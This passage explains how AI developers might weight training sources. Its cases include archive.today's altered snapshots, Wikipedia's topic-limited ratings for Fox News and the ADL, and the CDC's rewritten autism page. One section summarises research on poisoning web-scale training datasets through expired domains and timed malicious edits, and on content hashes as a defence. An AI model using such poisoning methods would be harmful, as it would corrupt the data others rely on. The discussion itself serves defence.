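On 18 February, editors produced evidence that the operator had changed some snapshots, replacing an alias linked to the operator with Patokallio's name. In one example, an old blog post unrelated to the dispute, the name appeared beside the comment box. The operator soon changed the snapshots back.

The editors could show this only because other archives held copies. Megalodon, a Japanese archive, had stored the altered version of the page, and someone had used a third archive, Ghostarchive, to save search results showing that the original name had returned (Nelson, 2026, *The Disintegration Loops*). Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archives, calls the incident the first known case of a major web archive maliciously altering its contents. He thinks the motive was petty, and nothing suggests that the new name misled anyone about the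 subject of the blog post.

The RfC closed on 20 February, after thirteen days. TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack* quotes the closing statement, which cites a "strong consensus" against sending readers to a site that hijacks their computers. The statement also says the operators had "altered the content of archived pages, rendering it unreliable". Editors were to deprecate archive.today at once, remove its links and put it on the spam blacklist as soon as practicable.

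About 695,000 archive links appeared on some 400,000 pages. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, editors were told they could delete the archive link if the original page was still online. Otherwise they were to look for a copy in another archive, such as the Wayback Machine or Ghostarchive.

Of the closers' two reasons, only the altered snapshots matter to an AI developer. The DDoS attack was a danger to people who clicked a link, and text in a training corpus does not carry that danger. If the operator had attacked the blog but left the snapshots alone, Wikipedia would still have had good reason to remove the links, but a developer would have had much less reason to lower the archive's authority weight.

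Altered snapshots can reach AI systems. In 2025 the journalist Henk van Ess found that chatbots were reading paywalled articles through web archives, and in one case ChatGPT retrieved an article from The Economist through archive.today. A model that does this attributes the text to The Economist, although the archive's anonymous operator could have changed it after it was archived.

### Was one incident enough?

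In the comments below Mitchsavl's report, an editor asked how anyone knew that archive.today was willing to tamper with its snapshots in general, "beyond the single case". Mitchsavl replied that the operator had a history of malicious practices, and pointed to the earlier RfCs. The editor also complained that the RfC had closed just over seven hours after the report of tampering, although Mitchsavl's dates put the two events two days apart.

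The objector was right about the history. Using an unapproved bot to spread links shows contempt for Wikipedia's rules, but it isn't evidence of forgery. The known alterations all relate to one quarrel, and the true number could be tiny. If the operator had altered one snapshot in 100,000, about seven of Wikipedia's 695,000 links would have led to an altered page, a far lower error rate than any newspaper's.

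But nobody could have confirmed a rate that low. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered snapshot at that rate, editors would have needed to check about 300,000 of them at random, each against an independent copy. Many snapshots had no such copy, which was why editors wanted to keep the archive. So the fact that nobody has found other cases is weak evidence that there are none. The known case was found while hundreds of people were examining the site because of the attack.

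The alterations are also unlikely to be random. An operator who changes snapshots to hurt an opponent will change the ones that bear on a dispute, and somebody may later cite those pages as proof. One incident showed that the operator could rewrite a snapshot without leaving a public trace and was willing to do it over a personal grudge. The number of incidents mattered less than the lack of any outside check. If an archive shared its original files with other institutions, one bad incident would call for a much milder response, because those institutions could find the altered pages and restore them.

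Later events made the decision look better, though they can't have justified it at the time. Patokallio, who is a party to the dispute, writes that in June archive.today briefly redirected visitors from Wikipedia to the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper. An anonymous user, whom he suspects of being the operator, then threatened to delete every snapshot that Wikipedia linked to. An administrator had earlier declined to blacklist the archive across all Wikimedia projects on the basis of English Wikipedia's decision, because so many other wikis used it, but a global ban followed on 15 June.

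### Why CNET's old articles kept their standing

A downgrade should reach old pages if the fault could have affected them, whether the institution is a newspaper or an archive. CNET's fault was in how it wrote new articles, so it could not affect a review published in 2018. Because archive.today's fault was in how it kept pages, it could affect a snapshot from 2013 as easily as one from last week.

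News sites can also rewrite their own old pages. One former CNET employee asked the site to remove her byline in case it used AI to revise her articles. In August 2023 CNET deleted thousands of old articles to improve its position in Google's results, though it first sent a copy of each to the Wayback Machine. Publishers also revise old pages for political reasons, as some American federal health agencies have since 2025. The good rating for CNET's early work therefore applies to the text as it stood at the time, and to the page now at the same address only if nobody has changed it.

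A developer therefore needs the date the publisher released each page and the date a crawler captured the copy in the corpus. These hypothetical pages show how to use both dates.

| Page | Captured | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| CNET review from 2018 | 2019 | Full weight |
| CNET review from 2018 | 2024 | Full weight if it matches an earlier copy, otherwise the weight for 2024 |
| CNET finance article from December 2022 | Any date | Reduced weight |
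| archive.today snapshot of a 2015 news story | 2026 | Leave out unless another archive's copy matches |
| The same snapshot | 2018 | Usable with caution, since nobody knows when the tampering began |

As the last row shows, nothing the operator did in 2026 could alter a snapshot that a developer downloaded in 2018. Copying the archive's pages after the discovery is much less useful. During the RfC, several editors proposed copying the snapshots to Wikipedia's own platform and removing the hidden code. That would have protected readers from the attack and the pages from further changes, but it would also have preserved any alterations already made.

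### Expired domains and pages that change after listing

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) had described a similar weakness in training data three years earlier. The datasets it examined were lists of web addresses, mostly of captioned images. The compilers look at the content when they make the list, and each developer downloads the content from those addresses later. If it changes in between, the developer trains on something the compilers never saw.

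The researchers found that some of the listed domains had expired and were for sale, so a stranger could have bought them cheaply and put anything at the old addresses. They also considered datasets built from periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A false edit that volunteers would soon remove can still enter the dataset if it is online when the site is copied.

For lists of addresses, they recommended that the compilers publish a content hash beside each address. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. With SHA-256, a common method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can compute the hash again after downloading and reject anything that has changed. For periodic copies, they suggested making the time of copying hard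 to predict, or waiting long enough for volunteers to remove bad edits.

A domain can change hands without expiring. FindArticles once gave access to more than 11 million articles from magazines, newspapers and journals. In 2025 a Hong Kong company bought the domain and began publishing unrelated pages on it to sell advertising. Critics say that AI writes the pages and that the named journalists don't exist. The new site inherits the old library's links and, for a while, some of its standing with crawlers.

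The same operator had run archive.today for years and deliberately changed its contents, so a check for expired or recently sold domains would have found nothing wrong. A hash could have exposed the change if somebody else had stored it beforehand. If the operator had kept the only list of hashes, they could have computed new ones for the altered pages.

But hashes work less well on archived pages than on fixed files. Nelson shows a page in Perma.cc, another web archive, that looked different in 2026 than in 2019. The stored files had surely not changed, he writes, but the archive had updated the software that displays them. A hash of the displayed page would have raised a false alarm. He thinks the best remedy is for archives to share their original capture files, but he doubts this will happen, and archive.today may never have kept such files. He therefore wants archives to be able to copy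 one another's pages faithfully, so that an honest archive can prove it has changed nothing.

Web archives currently copy pages from one another badly. Nelson passed one tweet from the Wayback Machine to archive.today, then to Perma.cc, and then back to the Wayback Machine. Each copy lost information, and much of the original was missing from the last one.

### What a corpus should record

A developer who wants to revise a source's weight for particular periods should store at least four things with each page: its publication date, its capture date, a hash of the original file and a hash of the extracted text. The text hash stays the same when only the advertisements or layout change. The hashes take little storage, since a billion SHA-256 hashes, at 32 bytes each, fit in 32 gigabytes.

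A hash can show that a text has changed, but not whether the change is a forgery or an honest correction. Throwing out every changed page would punish newspapers that correct their mistakes. When the hashes don't match, the developer should therefore compare the two versions, which is possible only if they have kept the earlier one.

Publication dates also need checking, because publishers supply them. A site with a good rating up to 2020 and a bad one afterwards could get the better rating for new articles by backdating them. An independent capture date limits this, since a page that a crawler fetched in 2019 cannot have been written in 2023. But if a page dated 2018 first appears in a 2024 crawl, it might be backdated, or earlier crawls might have missed it.

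With reliable dates, a developer can give each period its own weight in the formula for a source's share of training. With nᵢₖ tokens from source i in period k, each at weight wᵢₖ, the formula becomes

share of source i = Σₖ wᵢₖnᵢₖ / Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖnⱼₖ

A hypothetical site has 8 million tokens from before its decline and 2 million from after it. If all of its text has a weight of 2, the model trains on 16 million tokens of sound text and 4 million of doubtful text. Cutting the weight to 0.5 for the whole site reduces the doubtful text to 1 million tokens, but also reduces the sound text to 4 million. Cutting it only for the later period reduces the doubtful text by the same amount and keeps all 16 million tokens of sound text.

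Earlier copies are becoming harder to get. The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that publishers have been blocking the Internet Archive because they fear AI companies will collect their articles from it. It quotes Nelson calling the archive and Common Crawl "collateral damage" in the publishers' fight with AI companies. By mid-2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis cited in Techdirt's *wayback machine* posts. Many belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers. If a new owner of one of these papers rewrites its old stories, there may be no independent copy to compare them with. The Guardian, which had also restricted access, is working with the Internet Archive on a solution.

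## Fox News and the Anti-Defamation League: downgrades limited to a topic

Wikipedia's editors rate CNET according to when an article came out. They have also given some sources topic-limited ratings, which apply only to named subjects, because a source can do careful work on most subjects and poor work on a few. Two of the best-known cases are Fox News, an American television network and website with a conservative audience, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that fights antisemitism and tracks hate groups.

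### How Fox News came to have two ratings

Editors held their first major discussion of Fox News in 2010 and rated it politically biased but generally reliable, a rating that lasted ten years.

On 7 June 2020 an editor opened an RfC about Fox's reporting on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 303*, 2020). The question excluded opinion hosts such as Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, whom editors rate separately. Participants could choose among four ratings, from generally reliable down to deprecated, as the Daily Mail had been. The editor also asked whether the website, Fox's local affiliates and the coverage of American politics needed separate ratings. Wikipedia cited foxnews.com more than 15,000 times, so a single rating for everything would have affected many articles.

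Critics cited a retracted story on Fox's website that falsely connected Seth Rich, a murdered Democratic Party employee, with WikiLeaks. They also cited misleading coverage of COVID-19 and a leaked email in which, according to one editor, Fox's Washington managing editor told journalists to dispute the scientific consensus on climate change. During the debate, Fox expressed regret for publishing digitally altered images of a protest in Seattle.

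Fox's defenders answered that every newsroom makes mistakes, that Fox corrects its own, and that many of the examples came from the talk shows. Some also objected that the critics were quoting Fox's competitors. In a separate thread that July, one editor argued that nobody should cite CNN for Fox's errors, because Wikipedia's policy warns against media groups that discredit their rivals. Most participants disagreed. Fox had already apologised for the error, which was cropping Donald Trump out of a photograph. Such an admission is useful evidence because accepting it doesn't require trusting the rival that reported the error.

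Three administrators closed the RfC on 21 July. They found no consensus on Fox's reliability in politics and science, and advised editors to use it with caution for contentious claims on those subjects. They considered Fox generally reliable on everything else, and its local stations too, because hardly anyone had complained about either. They also found reasonable agreement that Fox did not blatantly make up facts, apart from sensational headlines and doctored photographs. *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source* (Cohen, 2020) attributes the downgrade to too many examples of misleading and inaccurate reporting. This was the critics' view, and the closers had recorded disagreement about it.

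The administrators told CNN (2020) that in disputes over politics or science, an editor who wanted to rely on Fox would now have to make the case for it. Before the change, an editor who objected to a Fox citation had to argue against it.

### Does the fault stay inside the topic?

An editor called Aquillion argued in the 2020 debate that it was a mistake to treat Fox as unsafe on only a few subjects. In Aquillion's view, Fox's management put its political mission ahead of accuracy and could do so on any subject. The pandemic was the main example, because a list of Fox's weak subjects drawn up in 2019 would not have included a new virus.

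The disagreement is about what causes the errors. A shortage of experts on a science desk affects only science coverage, but managers who tell reporters what to write can cause errors in any subject that interests them, so a list of unreliable subjects will always be a little out of date. The climate email is consistent with both arguments because it gave an instruction about one subject, but the people behind it could have given instructions about others.

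The lack of complaints about Fox's other coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because editors argue about politics far more than about sport or weather. One editor did raise a concern outside the carve-out, suspecting that several flattering articles about a coffee company were undisclosed advertising, although another editor saw no sign of a paid scheme. Nobody in the debate checked a random sample of Fox's non-political stories. If checkers had found no serious errors in 300 of them, they could have been 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 1%, which would have been a much better reason to leave the rating alone.

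### The same label for a different reason

In July 2022 another editor opened an RfC on the website's coverage of politics and science. By September the discussion had grown to 637,011 bytes, according to The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2022), and had attracted press attention.

The new evidence included failed fact checks and an unfavourable rating from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites. The person who opened the discussion also quoted press reports that Fox had laid off research and fact-checking staff and that its website was running more write-ups of its opinion shows. These write-ups matter to anyone rating news and opinion separately, because the news pages can repeat a host's claim by reporting what the host said.

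The editor who closed the discussion on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*) gave less weight to arguments about the talk shows, since most outlets run opinion separately from news, but he did count misleading headlines. He concluded that Fox was "marginally reliable" and generally not good enough to support exceptional claims. Fox had the same label in 2020, when editors had failed to agree on a rating, but now they agreed that it did not deserve the better one. A developer who stored only the label would have missed this change. In 2023 editors lowered the rating to generally unreliable.

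| Year | Politics and science | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Generally reliable, though biased | Generally reliable |
| 2020 | No consensus | Generally reliable |
| 2022 | Marginally reliable, by agreement | Not in question |
| 2023 | Generally unreliable | Unchanged |

One participant in 2022 wrote that editors should not have to "separate good Fox from bad Fox". Another argued, much as the closers had in the Daily Mail case, that editors could cite a better source instead. That argument is weaker for a training corpus, because a developer can apply a lower weight to thousands of articles without reading them.

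Editors also questioned why politics and science shared a rating. The closer suggested that future discussions might treat them separately, because most participants had discussed only politics. One participant could not imagine a medical claim for which Fox would be the right source, but thought its coverage of political events could be quite decent. Another said the problem was coverage of politically contested science, such as climate change and COVID-19, and did not extend to a story about a space telescope. If that is right, "science" is too broad a label, and the rating also lowers trust in coverage that nobody had faulted.

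### The Anti-Defamation League

In May 2024, Wikipedia's perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*) still gave the ADL a single rating for all topics. It rated the ADL generally reliable, including on hate groups and extremism in the United States. According to the entry, editors should attribute the ADL's labels for people and organisations to the ADL, and some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine.

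By then editors were already reconsidering the ADL. In a March thread on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 434*, 2024), they discussed a Guardian report that the ADL had described grassroots calls to protest against Israel's military campaign as "pro-Hamas activism". One editor thought the description went "far beyond mere bias" and amounted to falsehood. On 7 April an editor called Loki opened an RfC there in three parts, explaining that the topics might well have different outcomes (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard*, 2024). About 120 editors took part over two months.

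The Washington Times (2024) quotes Loki's argument that the ADL often acted as a pro-Israel lobbying organisation and that this compromised its ability to report facts. Others noted that the ADL had changed its method to count pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They cited statements by its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, which the ADL's own staff had criticised. They also objected to its use of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which critics consider too broad.

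Saying that protesters support Hamas when they only oppose a war is a more serious fault than counting by a definition that may be slanted. If an organisation publishes its definition, readers who prefer another can allow for the difference, but no choice of definition excuses a false statement about the protesters. An administrator who assessed the discussion relied on evidence of the more serious fault. He found that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it, enough to taint its reputation for accuracy on the subject, and that it habitually conflated criticism of the Israeli government with antisemitism.

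| Subject | Finding in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Israel and Palestine | Generally unreliable, including where the conflict and antisemitism meet, such as in labelling pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic |
| Antisemitism otherwise | Roughly reliable when Israel and Zionism are not involved |
| Hate-symbols database | Reliable that a symbol exists and for simple facts about it, but not for complex details such as its history |

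The finding on the database goes further than a topic limit by separating kinds of claim within a single page. An editor may cite an entry for what a symbol is but need another source for its origin.

Many readers never heard of these distinctions. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency broke the story under a headline about a "Wikipedia ban", and CNN reported that editors had overwhelmingly called the ADL unreliable on antisemitism. The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* compared the reports with the closing statement and called them "just wrong". Timing probably explains some of the confusion. As late as 20 June, the Washington Times wrote that editors might give the ADL the same rating on antisemitism, so reporters seem to have described part of the decision before editors had finished the rest. A system that learned about the ruling from the headlines would have downgraded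 the ADL on a subject where editors still trusted it.

The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimise" it. In a statement that Middle East Eye reprinted, it said editors who took its side had refuted every claim point by point, "but apparently facts no longer matter". More than 40 Jewish organisations, including the Jewish Federations of North America and B'nai B'rith International, criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene when volunteers classify sources. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, told JTA that if journalists also began to ignore the ADL's data, it would be a real problem for American Jews worried about rising antisemitism. Waxman's concern is a reason to keep a downgrade as narrow as the evidence allows, since few organisations collect such data.

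The ADL's *Damage Done*, an October 2026 report on Wikipedia, contends that bias still shapes the encyclopedia a year after an earlier ADL report, and that even the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. The ADL is a party to this dispute, and the report's subject overlaps with the one on which Wikipedia rates the ADL unreliable. But dismissing the complaint because of that rating would let Wikipedia's editors decide whether criticism of their own work counts. Outsiders can check the claim about banned editors because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article. The claim also matters to developers, since banning a biased editor does not remove the editor's text from Wikipedia or from the corpora that copy it.

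### The charge that the list is partisan

American conservatives have complained about the perennial sources list since at least 2019, when editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, called the list a blacklist in 2025, and the New York Post urged technology companies to block Wikipedia. The journalist Ashley Rindsberg had earlier described the list as the "creation of a single influential editor". *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an article on the site Pirate Wires, supports this complaint by comparing outlets' ratings. Mother Jones, The Intercept and the socialist magazine Jacobin are among those rated reliable, while The Federalist, The Post Millennial and Fox's political coverage are among those rated unreliable.

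A wider selection looks less one-sided.

| Rating | Left-leaning examples | Right-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The Guardian, The Nation, Jacobin | The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Telegraph, The Times |
| No consensus | Salon, Jezebel | National Review |
| Generally unreliable | Daily Kos, AlterNet | The Federalist, The Daily Wire |
| Deprecated | Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone, MintPress News | The Epoch Times, The Gateway Pundit, Newsmax |

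Editors have also applied a topic limit to Rolling Stone, a magazine with liberal politics, which they consider generally unreliable on politically and socially sensitive issues. These examples show that editors do downgrade left-wing outlets, but not that they use the same standard for both sides. Unequal numbers of downgrades on the two sides wouldn't settle that either, because biased raters and a real difference in accuracy could both produce them.

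A better test compares similar faults. *Biased Wikipedia Hurls Brickbats at Fox and Newsmax*, a conservative column in The Daily Signal, comes closer to this. It complains that Wikipedia's article on MSNBC did not mention the network's settlement of a defamation suit brought by a doctor, although Wikipedia covers the suits that voting-machine companies brought against conservative networks. The complaint concerns Wikipedia's articles about the networks, not its ratings of them, and a settlement isn't a verdict. Still, the column is right to ask whether editors would treat the same error the same way if the other side had made it.

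The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* answers that conservative media never committed to journalism as mainstream outlets did. This broad claim would need error rates to support it. The article also notes that editors deprecated the Media Research Center itself in 2020, partly because it had given cover to conspiracy theories. The group therefore has a grievance, which is a reason to check its figures but does not make them wrong.

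### Who stayed to do the rating

In 2023, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson offered an explanation that partly supports each side. He studied how English Wikipedia went from somewhat tolerating pseudoscience and conspiracy theories to actively debunking them. The written rule that articles must take a neutral point of view hardly changed, but it was ambiguous. Some editors thought it meant giving every view a hearing, while others thought it meant following the best evidence. The second group won most of the early disputes and gained influence. Many editors on the losing side became discouraged and left, which made later disputes easier for the winners, and their reading of the rule became the norm.

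Steinsson considers the result an improvement in accuracy, which is hard to dispute on pseudoscience. But he defines the losing camp as editors more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism". A person can hold conservative views on taxes and still accept the evidence on vaccines, so we can't tell from this combined category which of these views led editors to leave. The same process could also happen in a community where the winning side was wrong. When 120 editors reach a consensus about a source, they are a sample of the people who stayed, and some who would have objected may already have left.

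Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in 2002, wants to change its rules. In September 2025 he published nine proposals totaling 37,000 words. According to The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2025), they include abolishing "source blacklists", allowing competing articles on one subject, letting the public rate articles, and identifying the most powerful editors by their real names. The Signpost considers it odd that Sanger drew no lessons from Citizendium, the encyclopedia he founded in 2006, which had already tried a real-name rule.

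If the list were abolished, editors would still argue about sources, but they would do it article by article, probably with less consistent results, and outsiders would find it harder to see a pattern. Critics can count the conservative outlets with bad ratings only because editors publish the ratings. Competing articles would give minority views more room, but readers, and any model trained on the articles, would still need a way to choose between the versions.

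On 22 June 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger, accusing him of canvassing, or recruiting outsiders to influence a discussion. He had asked his 90,000 followers on X to support a project he called Intellectual Diversity. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) reports that the editor who closed the discussion found a clear consensus that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors also feared that his campaign amounted to calls to expose people's identities, although Sanger had said in 2025 that he did not support exposing people who relied on anonymity. Milder penalties lacked enough support. Editors also disputed the procedure, and a second administrator reinstated the ban after a further ten hours so that the discussion could run its full time. Sanger called the administrators "an anonymous mob with practically unlimited power".

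Canvassing is a danger to this way of rating sources. If 1% of Sanger's followers had joined the ADL discussion, they would have outnumbered the other participants by more than seven to one. The ban removed a prominent critic from the discussions in which editors set the ratings, which is the kind of departure Steinsson describes. It also gave people who already thought the process was closed another reason to think so. The ban is not evidence for or against his criticism of the list.

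### One source with two weights

A developer can limit a downgrade to a topic with the same formula used for a dated rating, letting k stand for a subject instead of a period. Suppose a news site has 4 million tokens on politics and science, where its reporting is poor, and 6 million on everything else, where it is good. The table shows how many million tokens of each a model would process in training.

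| Treatment | Politics and science | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 for the whole site | 8 | 12 |
| Weight of 0.5 for the whole site | 2 | 3 |
| Weight of 1.4 for the whole site | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 for politics and science, 2 for the rest | 2 | 12 |
| The same two weights, with an imperfect classifier | 2.6 | 11.6 |

As with dated ratings, a low weight for the whole site also cuts the good text. A compromise weight of 1.4 gives the same total as the two separate weights, but the model then trains on almost three times as much of the poor reporting. Separate weights also narrow the dispute, because someone who objects to the downgrade has to defend the site's politics coverage and can't cite its football reports instead.

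The last row assumes that a classifier decides what each page is about, and that it recognises 90% of the political and scientific pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The model then trains on 30% more of the poor reporting than the developer intended. In practice, the classifier would rarely mislabel an election result or a recipe. It would make most of its mistakes on pages like a footballer's protest or a story on vaccine rules, where people are also most likely to disagree about the right label.

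The section names that many news sites put in their web addresses are an easy substitute. But the publisher chooses those names, so a site could escape a low weight by moving its political stories to a section called "lifestyle". Fox's local stations are easier to separate, because they generally have their own sites.

Some material can't be divided by page. An annual count of antisemitic incidents is a single number, and if the ADL includes protests about Israel in it, the total combines the part that editors trust with the part they doubt. A developer could keep the breakdown by type of incident and give less weight to the total. The finding on hate symbols is hard to apply in pretraining for the same reason, since one paragraph may contain both a symbol's meaning and its history. It is easier to apply in retrieval, because the ranking can depend on the user's question. A retrieval tool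 could rank the ADL's database high for a question about what a symbol means and prefer a historian for a question about its origin.

A topic limit is also easier to defend when editors can give a reason for it in advance. Editors consider Arab News, a newspaper closely associated with the Saudi government, usable on subjects unrelated to that government, and they rate Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency lower on international politics than on general news. In both cases, editors can tell from the publisher's interests which topics are likely to be unreliable before they find any errors. The topic limit for Fox came from the complaints that editors happened to make, so it needs checking more often, including on topics nobody has complained about.

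## The CDC since 2025: downgrading a government health agency

A government agency gets new political leaders after most changes of government, whereas a newspaper may keep the same owner for decades. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency of the United States, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became head of HHS in February 2025. In November, HHS rewrote the CDC's page on vaccines and autism so that it no longer ruled out a link.

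An AI developer can't treat the CDC like a failing tabloid, because the agency still employs many scientists, collects data that nobody else has, and issues official advice that people need to know even when it is bad. The developer's rule also has to work under the next administration, when the agency's present critics may be running it.

### Pages removed and restored

On 31 January 2025, about two weeks before Kennedy took office, the CDC and other health agencies took down web pages to comply with President Donald Trump's executive order on "gender ideology". Doctors for America sued because its members used the pages in their work. On 11 February, a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore the pages temporarily. HHS did so, but added notices to some pages saying the administration rejected their content.

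Removing pages limits what a crawler can collect, but it doesn't make any page false. Copies saved before the removal were as reliable in February as in January, so developers had no reason to lower the weight of CDC text they already held. They did have a new reason to keep it, since officials had shown that they would edit the site for political ends.

### The rewrite of 19 November 2025

Until that evening, the CDC's page on autism stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes both the old and the new wording. A copy of the old page, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), saved on 7 August 2025, also survives outside the CDC.

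At the top of the new version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page, HHS says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

The page still has its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but now with an asterisk. According to a footnote, HHS kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, had backed Kennedy's nomination after Kennedy promised not to remove such statements. The heading now contradicts the text below it. This could mislead a retrieval system that splits pages into short passages, because a passage with the heading but not that text would look like the CDC's old advice.

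The agency's scientists had no part in the change. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* cites several CDC officials who said that political appointees at HHS devised the new text and told an employee in the acting director's office to post it. Previously, the agency changed such pages only after consulting specialists at its centres for developmental disabilities and for immunization. Kennedy later told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that none of the several CDC scientists she had spoken to had known about it.

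HHS defends the rewrite as a correction. It cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. The department argues that the old statement went beyond what studies had shown and that health agencies had repeated it to prevent vaccine hesitancy. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called the new page "a common-sense update" that reflected a commitment to "gold standard science".

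### What the studies can rule out

HHS has a point about some individual vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on medical questions, called the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A government review in 2021 found no new studies on the question. To be more exact, the CDC could have added a sentence about this gap in the evidence.

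The rewrite goes much further, using a gap in the research on particular vaccines to cast doubt on infant vaccines in general. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* acknowledges that researchers have not tested some vaccines separately. But they have tested the main explanations of how those vaccines might cause autism, including a mercury-based preservative, aluminium additives and the number of vaccines infants receive, and found no link.

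No study can meet the standard implied by "not ruled out", either. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that scientists can't prove the lack of an association, so they repeat related studies until the bulk of the evidence finds none. But a large study can limit how big an effect could be. KEYT (2025) describes one that HHS did not cite, a Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The diagnosis rate was 7% lower among children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine than among those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 2% higher. This result can't exclude an increase of 1%, but it makes an effect large enough to explain the rise in autism diagnoses unlikely.

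HHS did cite a larger Danish study, from July 2025, which covered 1.2 million children and found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The page mentions this result but uses two of the paper's 15 supplementary figures and tables to cast doubt on it. In one, each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018. That estimate rests on few cases, and the researchers made more than 540 secondary comparisons. Even if aluminium had no effect, one would expect about 27 of those (540 × 0.05) to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, roughly half of them in the direction of harm.

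The remaining evidence on the page is weaker still. A 2014 study compared the rise in autism cases with the rise in vaccine aluminium over the same years, when many other things also rose, and it had no data on which children had received which vaccines. The page also describes a study in which parents of boys vaccinated against hepatitis B as newborns reported autism three times as often, although government reviewers had examined that study in 2014 and judged the evidence insufficient.

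The Inquirer noted that HHS had cited no new research to support the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American paediatricians, says more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, show no link.

### A page that changes with Senate votes

In July 2026, while the Senate's health committee was considering Erica Schwartz, Trump's nominee for CDC director, HHS edited the page again, adding the sentence "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy, who had not said whether he would support Schwartz, called the edit a "sign of good faith" and announced that he would. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee but pumps brakes* points out that the page still claimed that studies had not ruled out a link.

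The hepatitis B study was also still on the page in July, although its publisher had retracted it in May. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that an independent statistical reviewer had found "fundamental methodological flaws" in it. HHS had rewritten this page in the name of data quality, and it edited the text in July without removing the study, which makes the lapse harder to explain as an oversight that any agency could make.

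On 30 July Cassidy said the administration was committed to removing more vaccine misinformation from the site (Owermohle, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*). The Senate confirmed Schwartz on 5 August by 51 votes to 44 (Huang, 2026, *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC director, filling a leadership vacuum*). The July edit was the last to attract press coverage, and it left the main claim of the November rewrite in place.

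The accurate heading on this page is there because of one political bargain, and the sentence added in July is there because of another. A developer who read the July edit as a sign of recovery would be crediting the CDC's scientists with a change that a senator negotiated. Because the page's wording depends on whose vote the administration needs, it is now poor evidence of either recovery or decline at the agency.

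Five days after the confirmation, Trump ordered that fewer vaccines be recommended for children. The order does not mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who runs the Coalition of Autism Scientists, called the project "about the most closed project that I've ever heard of".

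### How far should distrust extend?

Experts who criticised the rewrite drew different conclusions about the rest of the agency's work. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist, asked why anyone should trust the CDC at all. Houry said only that she would not trust its information on autism. Ari Ne'eman, a health policy researcher at Harvard, thought people now had good reason to suspect anything "from this administration regarding the science of autism", which limits the distrust to one topic and one administration. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina has advised readers to avoid the CDC on some topics but to keep using its flu and wastewater data.

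Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers for political slant and factual reliability, had already downgraded the whole agency. Its entry *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, updated on 7 October 2025, calls the agency a "questionable source" with low credibility and scores it 6.8 for bias ("Right") and 6.1 for factual reporting ("Mixed").

That was six weeks before the rewrite, and events soon supported the raters. Their reasons include the views of the acting director, Jim O'Neill, and false statements about vaccine safety by members of the CDC's reconstituted vaccine committee. The entry's section on failed fact checks lists no CDC page and refers instead to Kennedy's record. Staffing can be a useful warning because it changes before the publications do, but if raters may downgrade an agency because of its leaders' opinions, they can do so after any election.

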